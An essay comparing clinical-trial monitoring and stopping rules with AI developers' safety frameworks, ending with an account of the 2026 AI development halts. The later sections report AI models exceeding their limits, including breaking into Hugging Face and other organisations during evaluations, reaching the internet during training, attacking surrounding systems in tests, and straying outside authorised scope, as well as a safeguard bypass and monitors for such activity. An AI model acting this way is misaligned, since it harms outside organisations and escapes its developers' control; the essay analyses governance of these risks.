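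### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats die at a higher rate than other survivors. During the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The trial compared these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with placebo. It aimed to enrol 4,400 patients and detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths.

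*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial's monitoring board worked. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the board recommended cutting that risk to 2.5% and adding a boundary for harm at the same level. The board called the harm boundary advisory because its members did not want to be bound by it. In January 1988, before they had any outcome data, the members decided to view results under coded labels, and they could ask for the key whenever they needed it.

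In September 1988 the board saw results for 1,147 patients. Three of the 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 on "Drug Y". If the drugs made no difference, chance would split 22 deaths that unevenly only about once in 1,200 times. But 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the planners expected, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. The board made no recommendation, chose not to learn which drug was which, and planned to meet again in six months.

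Because the groups were coded, the board did not know whether the drugs were preventing sudden deaths or causing them. If Drug Y was the placebo, the active drugs had prevented about five sixths of the sudden deaths, and a careful committee would want more data before believing it. If Drug Y was the active treatment, the drugs were killing people. The board's decision to wait was much easier to defend in the first case. However, its stated reasons were the small number of deaths and the trial's long-term aim, so it might have waited even if it had known which group was which.

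Drug Y was the active treatment. The trial's coordinating centre summarised the data every month, and in late January 1989 it warned the sponsor, the US heart institute, that the difference had grown. The board learned which treatment was which in a conference call on 2 March. It asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and to search the hospitals for unreported events.

When the board met on 16 and 17 April, the combined results for the three drugs had crossed the harm boundary. Most of the events were in the encainide and flecainide groups and their placebo groups, so the board recommended dropping those two drugs. The sponsor learned of the recommendation the same day and the principal investigators the next. By then the trial had recorded only 15% of the expected events.

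| Results | Active drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| September 1988, sudden deaths, all three drugs, as the board saw them | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| September 1988, after adding late reports | 22 | 10 |
| Spring 1989, deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests, encainide and flecainide | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 |
| Spring 1989, deaths from any cause, encainide and flecainide | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |

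The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death on the two drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. For deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests, the ratio was 3.6. By the end of the trial, 56 of 755 patients on the drugs and 25 of 743 on placebo had died, according to the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the death tolls as 63 and 26, but those totals include eight people whom doctors resuscitated.

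According to DeMets and Friedman, the September figures would have crossed the harm boundary. If the board had stopped the trial then, the late reports would have embarrassed it, because they brought the count to 22 to 10, which would no longer have crossed the boundary. Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 20 times, and doctors who believed in the drugs could have dismissed the result. But waiting exposed more patients to possible harm, because about 580 more entered the comparison between the September meeting and the end of March, roughly half of them on the active drugs.

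The board had too little evidence to judge moricizine, though early results leaned slightly in the drug's favour. It recommended continuing with moricizine alone in a redesigned trial. In the original trial, every patient had taken active drugs during a run-in period, so the investigators could not tell whether the first doses were dangerous. In the redesigned trial, they randomly assigned patients to moricizine or placebo for the two-week run-in as well.

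In April 1991 the coded run-in results showed 12 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. This time the board asked which group was which, and learned that the 12 were on moricizine. The count had not crossed the harm boundary, and the main comparison showed no clear trend, so the board let the trial continue for another three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%. The board recommended stopping. The final run-in count, once all the reports were in, was 17 to 3.

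### Should the committee itself be blinded?

Coded results are supposed to keep a committee impartial. If the members don't know which group received the new drug, their hopes for it can't affect how they interpret a difference between the groups. Meinert (1998), in *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, argues that this impartiality is not worth the loss of competence, because to protect patients, the members need to know whether a difference favours the new treatment.

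His strongest point is that a committee can't apply the lower standard of proof for harm if it doesn't know which result is the harmful one. A statistician who holds the key could check the harm boundary for the committee, but this would help only with outcomes that have a boundary, and any warning would reveal the direction of the effect.

Meinert also describes practical problems with masking. Members who want to probe a difference must request two sets of analyses, one for each possible meaning. The staff must remove or separate any data that would reveal the treatments, such as characteristic side effects, and this makes errors more likely. Some members guess the code anyway and have to pretend otherwise, which makes the discussion awkward. A committee may be free to ask for the key, but he argues that its members hesitate because others will take the request as a sign that the trial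 is about to change.

The arrhythmia trial only partly supports him. The board left the code unbroken in September 1988 despite a large difference, but in April 1991 it unblinded itself in response to a total of 15 deaths, before the data had crossed any boundary. The earlier shock had evidently made it easier for the board to ask for the code. A charter could have the same effect by requiring the statistician to reveal the code whenever a difference reaches a stated size.

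Some later trials have kept coded group labels as the default. In the *Transfusion requirements in septic shock (TRISS) trial*, the committee stays blinded unless the interim analysis strongly indicates benefit or harm and the committee then asks to be unblinded. A trial of a cholesterol drug, *Atorvastatin for reduction of 28-day mortality in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, keeps the true labels in a closed envelope with someone outside the study, who opens it only if the committee decides to unblind for safety.

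Codes hide the treatment groups' identities only weakly, so the FDA counts even coded comparisons as unblinded. They also keep a safety committee from knowing which group received which treatment, the fact it needs most. Meinert offers no comparison of masked and unmasked committees, but for trials in which patients may die, his argument against masking is more convincing than the argument for it.

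### The aducanumab futility stop

In the arrhythmia trial, the board had to interpret deaths that had already happened. A futility analysis also depends on a forecast. Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The plan included a futility analysis once about half the patients could have completed 18 months of treatment, and the criterion for futility was a conditional power below 20%.

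Biogen ended both trials in March 2019, after an independent committee carried out the futility analysis. Later that year, the company reported results that included data gathered after the analysis's cut-off. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined about 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference, but ENGAGE showed no benefit.

The forecast had pooled the two trials, assuming that the drug would have the same effect in both. Suppose that two trials are halfway through, with z-scores of 1.4 and −0.6. The first trial's conditional power is 51% if its remaining patients respond like its earlier ones, but 17% if they respond like the average of both trials. With a 20% threshold, the trial would therefore continue under the first assumption but stop under the second.

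The forecast also assumed that later patients would resemble earlier ones, but Biogen had changed the protocol partway through, which allowed more of the later patients to receive the full high dose. The 20% threshold was ordinary. The error came mainly from the planners' assumptions, and having a committee did not prevent it. A lower threshold might have kept EMERGE running by luck, but it would not have corrected the forecast.

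The later data do not prove that the drug works. Two trials of the same design disagreed, and both had ended before all their patients finished treatment. The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 based on its effect on amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Stopping for futility spared patients further exposure to a drug that may not work, but it also kept the trials from collecting data that might have shown whether it does.

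### Do early stops exaggerate benefits?

Trials stop early for benefit when their results look unusually good, which may be partly luck. Victor Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 such trials in 2005. I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* reports that the trials had typically enrolled about 64% of the planned patients and stopped after one interim analysis. Many showed implausibly large effects, and the published papers did not always explain why the trial stopped.

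That review had no comparison group, so it could not show how much each effect was exaggerated. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, all addressing the same 63 medical questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials of a treatment showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events.

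Statisticians reply that this comparison is itself lopsided. For example, many trials might test a drug that really lowers blood pressure by 3 mm. The standard error of the measured effect is 1.4 mm halfway through each trial and 1 mm at the end. If a trial stops halfway when the z-score reaches 3, the measured drop must be at least 4.2 mm for it to stop, which is more than the true 3 mm.

About 19% of these trials stop early, and they show an average drop of 5.0 mm. The rest average 2.8 mm, which is slightly too low because the trials with the luckiest first halves have stopped. This large gap appears even though each trial followed its rule correctly. The average across all the trials, weighted by size, is exactly 3 mm.

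Steven Goodman, a statistician at Johns Hopkins, reports in I.M. Matters that the average estimate across all trials with statistical stopping guidelines differs little from the true effect. A trial stopped early also has a wider margin of error, so readers can see that its estimate is uncertain. He argues that if a treatment saves lives, it may not matter whether it cuts deaths by 10% or 20%.

Goodman is right about the average, but doctors often have to decide from one stopped trial, and in the example that trial overstates the benefit by two thirds. The size of the benefit matters most when the treatment also does harm. I.M. Matters cites a trial of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in patients having surgery. That trial stopped early after 20 main events, with an apparent 80% reduction in deaths, and guidelines then recommended the treatment. A later trial of more than 8,000 patients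 ran to completion and found 30% fewer heart attacks, but twice as many disabling strokes and about 30% more deaths. The two trials used different beta-blockers, so early stopping may not explain all of the difference in their results.

Montori's best guess is that a trial should record 200 to 400 events before stopping for benefit, or fewer if the treatment's harms are already known or negligible. Gordon Guyatt, an epidemiologist at McMaster University, would not stop trials early for benefit at all. That would remove the exaggeration of benefit, but some patients would stay on the worse treatment after the evidence was clear. Requiring a minimum number of events is a better compromise because it limits stopping when luck has the most influence.

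### Could a rule replace the committee?

*Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 accounts of monitoring, including that of the arrhythmia trial. The editors conclude that "no single rule or algorithm can replace the wisdom and judgment" of a committee. They chose the cases largely from their own experience and contacts with colleagues, and people involved in each trial wrote them up. Such accounts can show that committees meet situations their plans did not cover, but not that committees decide better than a good rule would, because nobody applied such a rule to the same trials for comparison.

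The arrhythmia trial gives the claim only mixed support. The harm boundary covered the three drugs together, and the board needed judgement to see that moricizine should be treated separately and given a better run-in. But if the board had applied the boundary mechanically in September 1988, it would have stopped about seven months earlier than it did, and it would have been right about the drugs, although its count was incomplete. If it had ended the whole trial when the combined results crossed the boundary in April 1989, the patients who died on moricizine in the second phase would not have received it there. However, doctors might then have switched their other patients to moricizine, with no evidence against it.

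The aducanumab trials also don't show whether judgment works better than a fixed rule. Someone who noticed the two trials diverging could have questioned the forecast, but a rule requiring a separate forecast for each trial could have raised the same doubt.

A fair test would use a broad sample of finished trials. Researchers would write a complete rule in advance, covering benefit, harm, futility and late reports, and apply it to the data exactly as each committee had them. They would then compare the rule's decisions and the committee's with the results of full follow-up or later trials. The trials in which a committee overruled its boundary would be the most informative. If the rule did at least as well as the committees in those trials, that would count against the textbook claim.

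Researchers could also give the same closed report to several independent committees. Frequent disagreement would mean that whether a trial continues depends partly on who sits on its committee. The interim data that the FDA asks sponsors to archive would make both studies possible. But after a committee stops a trial, nobody can observe what its remaining patients would have shown, so researchers would have to rely on later trials to tell whether the stop was right.

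## What AI stopping criteria say and how the halts of 2026 were decided

AI developers publish their stopping criteria in documents that most call safety policies or frameworks. Most of these documents set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

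A clinical trial's stopping boundary depends on one number, but an AI developer's halt usually depends on two findings: that a model has reached a threshold, and that the safeguards for that level aren't ready. A company with those safeguards in place can continue past the threshold. People therefore have to judge both how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are ready before the rule requires a halt.

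### OpenAI's halting clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

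A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

At that point OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the clause ends the halt once OpenAI has written these down. OpenAI must still reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but it decides what is sufficient. The clause also does not specify whether "further development" means all work on the model or only training that would make it more capable.

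OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of the framework, the group can advise approving a release, running more tests, or strengthening protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The roles are divided much as they are between a data monitoring committee and a trial sponsor, except that the advisers work for the company whose product they are judging.

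### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause development. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did.

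Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. In a post that day, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

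Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and to safeguards that no single company could provide. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The company's other argument was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

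The ambiguity of the thresholds is a poor reason to give up the pledge. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed the model had and added the safeguards, so the thresholds worked even when they were imprecise. Monitoring committees handle the same uncertainty by requiring less proof of harm. The argument about competition is stronger, but Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

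Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy.

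Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled year would bring about 81-fold.

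In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below that part of the threshold.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The two also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

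Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, a condition similar to the one for monitoring committee members. But the policy requires their review only in some cases, chiefly when Anthropic has heavily redacted a report on a highly capable model. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the company doesn't have to wait for their comments before deciding.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in its notes on version 3.1 of its policy that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The policy now leaves almost every pause to the company's discretion.

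### Google DeepMind and the other frameworks

*Common Elements* describes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes without safeguards. The levels cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

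One of the levels concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. No test score measures expected harm, so someone at the company has to estimate it. *Common Elements* lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development.

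Other companies' wording ranges from firm to very loose. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI lists numerical thresholds, which would make compliance easy to check, but describes them as measures it "may utilize".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

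Their criteria call for companies to commit to pausing if they cannot achieve the safeguards that a threshold requires. Most of the companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic earned the top score, 34%, before it rewrote its policy, so that score does not describe its current commitments.

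These promises can have some legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A clause under which a company "may consider" pausing would be almost impossible to violate.

### Few laws require anyone to stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, but it rarely specifies when they should do so. In the United States, Congress has created no general power to halt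 an AI system, and state laws mostly impose duties to report, assess or disclose.

Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. This probably overstates how often people fail to act, because a dangerous system stopped in time may never cause an incident to record. Where the harm was economic, social or a matter of false information, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harm and for AI agents, which act on their own through software tools, they mostly lacked the technical means.

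### The halts of 2026

With so few legal requirements, the halts of 2026 depended mainly on the companies' own policies and judgement.

| Halt | What came before it | Written criterion | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A way around the safeguards | None published | US Commerce Department | A fix, then staged restoration by 1 July |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
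| Parts of the work on Astra, from August | Signs of Critical cyber ability | Yes, but OpenAI did not halt all work | OpenAI | New security requirements, one job at a time |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and some training, summer | Break-ins during evaluations | None in its scaling policy that clearly applied | Anthropic | Resumed training after several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | For the affected run only | OpenAI | Repairs and a ban on internet access, after 11 days |
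| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | No published pass mark | OpenAI | Still on hold in November |

### The June export directive

A government ordered only one of these halts, which began on 12 June. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

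According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier explicitly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models, and it provided no legal basis for the directive.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. Without a published criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the bypass was serious enough to justify the order.

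The condition for ending the halt was much clearer than the reason for starting it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and access returned in stages, with Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. The same summer, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

### The pause after the Hugging Face break-in

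Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

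OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the break-in. In August, OpenAI had attributed the slowdown to the break-in, the first signs of Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its research. Neither post cites a threshold that required the pause, so this was a discretionary halt. Neither names who made the decision.

OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

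### Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the framework's halting clause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had reached the Critical level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

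The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI acted earlier than required, when it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

But OpenAI did less than the text prescribes. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and continued the rest with tighter isolation and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs to move into more secure environments. It gave priority to safety and alignment work.

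On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, making it the first model to receive that label. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

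In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened a particular file. It combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The designation required judgment because the threshold refers to flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and decided that these results were enough.

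In the same post, OpenAI also judged that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI gave no pass mark for either test, so a reader cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

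OpenAI would also limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, and monitors would automatically stop activity that looked unauthorised. The company warned that these monitors might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

| Part of the decision | What the framework prescribes | What OpenAI did with Astra |
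|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model reaches Critical | Acted when it could not rule out Critical |
| Response | Halt further development until a Critical standard exists | Paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest |
| Authority | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees | Announced the decisions without naming who made them |
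| Further development | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk | Resumed jobs as they met the new requirements |
| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk | Judged on 1 September that they did |

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads the clause. The company could argue that the requirements it announced on 7 August were the Critical standard, in which case the halt ended almost as soon as it began, at least for work that met them. It could also argue that the clause did not apply until the formal designation on 1 September, by which time the safeguards were ready. Both readings fit the wording, and the clause does not stop all work on the model under either. OpenAI's posts do not give a date on which it specified a Critical standard.

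OpenAI also controlled when the run restarted and when the declaration was made. It restarted its large run for future versions of Astra four days before it declared that Astra had reached the level at which development is supposed to halt. There is no evidence that it delayed the declaration so that it could restart the run first, and the extra evaluations took time. But in a clinical trial, an independent statistician would have reported that the threshold had been crossed to a committee outside the company.

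The threshold led OpenAI to pause some work and tell the public within a day, although no accident had involved Astra. But OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on all its latest models intended for release because of the Hugging Face break-in, for which it cited no threshold.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The new version might well be stricter, since the old one largely dates from 2023 and OpenAI had come to see the need for more monitoring during training. But a company that rewrites a rule just as it starts to apply can choose one that suits it, just as a sponsor can by changing a trial's main outcome after seeing the interim results.

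### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, which went well beyond its rule for alerts. In a statement on 1 December, the company said it had voluntarily paused to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the statement, notes that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents.

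OpenAI also abandoned a plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The reason, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), was that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

That explanation implies that the model failed some standard, but OpenAI has not published the score the model needed or the one it got. The decision was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, but the people applying it still had to decide how much straying was too much.

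### Anthropic's suspensions

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations over the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

No clause in the scaling policy clearly required either step. Its commitments to delay concern highly capable models and the state of the competition, and a misconfigured test involves neither. The suspensions therefore look like uses of the discretion that Anthropic had reserved for itself in the spring. A company can evidently stop work without having pledged to, at least when that means losing a few weeks of some of its training.

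Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, the company said the decision was independent of any security incidents. That statement rules out security incidents as the trigger but does not identify the actual one, so outsiders cannot predict what would lead Anthropic to delay pretraining again.

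### New criteria since October

OpenAI has since adopted a fixed rule based on part of its September experience. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet despite the ban, the work now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The August procedure had left that decision to the staff on call.

An automatic stop makes sense for this event because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online. A false alarm interrupts one job, and nobody has to weigh the model's abilities against its safeguards. The Critical threshold requires that judgment, so it is much harder to automate.

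OpenAI's statement of 1 December contained a more ambitious proposal from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed each limit, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

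The suggested limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. Perplexity is a number, so a rule could use it directly, unlike the Critical threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

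Perplexity also doesn't show what a model can do with its knowledge. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical because it could break into well-defended software, and a score for predicting text would not have established that. The other evaluations would have to provide the evidence of danger, and people would again have to judge what the results meant.

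## Why bind the decision in advance, and what rigidity costs

When OpenAI wrote its halting clause, none of its models was near the Critical threshold, so promising to stop there was easy. Stopping a nearly finished model is much harder. By then the company has paid to train it, customers are waiting, and a rival may release something similar within weeks. The money already spent should not affect the decision, because stopping won't bring it back, but people find it hard to abandon a project they have paid for.

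*"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post, describes internal pressures against pausing at AI companies that plan to speed up now and pause later. Employees who don't know what they would do during a pause may fear for their jobs and push their managers to carry on. Researchers who disagree with a pause can take what they know to a competitor. Managers may also overlook evidence that would force them to give up a major plan. The post relies mostly on its author's management experience and on conversations, which is thin evidence about AI companies, but none of this behaviour would be surprising.

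Someone at a small company told Painter, METR's policy director, that meeting the security requirements in these policies might mean halting research and moving the whole team of 30 onto security (*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, 2025).

People who write a rule early can choose the threshold before they have a model to protect. They also give themselves time to prepare. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues for setting thresholds in advance. It points out that some safeguards take a long time to build and says that, without thresholds, decisions about safety "may become more ad hoc".

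### Time inconsistency

Economists long objected that binding rules seemed to add nothing. As Stanley Fischer recounted in 1988, a government with full discretion could adopt any policy that a good rule would prescribe.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a rule can produce better results than discretion, even when a government is competent and never changes its goals. They call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that the government will keep choosing the same way. A consistent policy can still turn out worse than a rule, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later.

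One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect the houses with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the protection. If the government could bind itself never to provide it, people wouldn't build there and the government would avoid the expense. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

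In the two-period version of the argument, the government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, other people choose x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. When the government comes to choose π₂, it can no longer change x₁, so it ignores the connection between them. The best plan made at the start also takes account of this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much the expected later policy changes what people do now. The factor in brackets is how much that change matters to society, both directly and through what people do later. Discretion does as well as a rule only if one of the two is zero. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflicting interests.

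Time inconsistency in this sense is different from giving in to pressure, and Kydland and Prescott explicitly say that short-sightedness is not the cause. But an AI developer could have both problems. If its staff expect the leadership to find a reason to continue past a threshold, they have little reason to build the safeguards early. When a model reaches the threshold without them, a halt would be long and expensive, so continuing looks like the better choice, just as protecting a flood plain looks like the better choice once houses have been built there.

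Painter says he has seen the opposite happen. When a company commits to a threshold, its leaders realise that unfinished security work could delay their next model, and they hire more people to do it. This is his impression from advising companies that chose to write such policies, and those companies may have cared more about security to begin with.

### When an interested party gathers the evidence

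*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models drug approval as a game between a drug company and an evaluator, such as a regulator. The drug is either good or bad, and both sides update the probability q that it is good as results arrive. The company pays for the research, can give up at any time, and profits from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The evaluator pays nothing for the research, gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one.

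They find that the evaluator does better by committing to an approval standard than by deciding afresh as results come in. Perhaps unexpectedly, it should commit to the more lenient standard.

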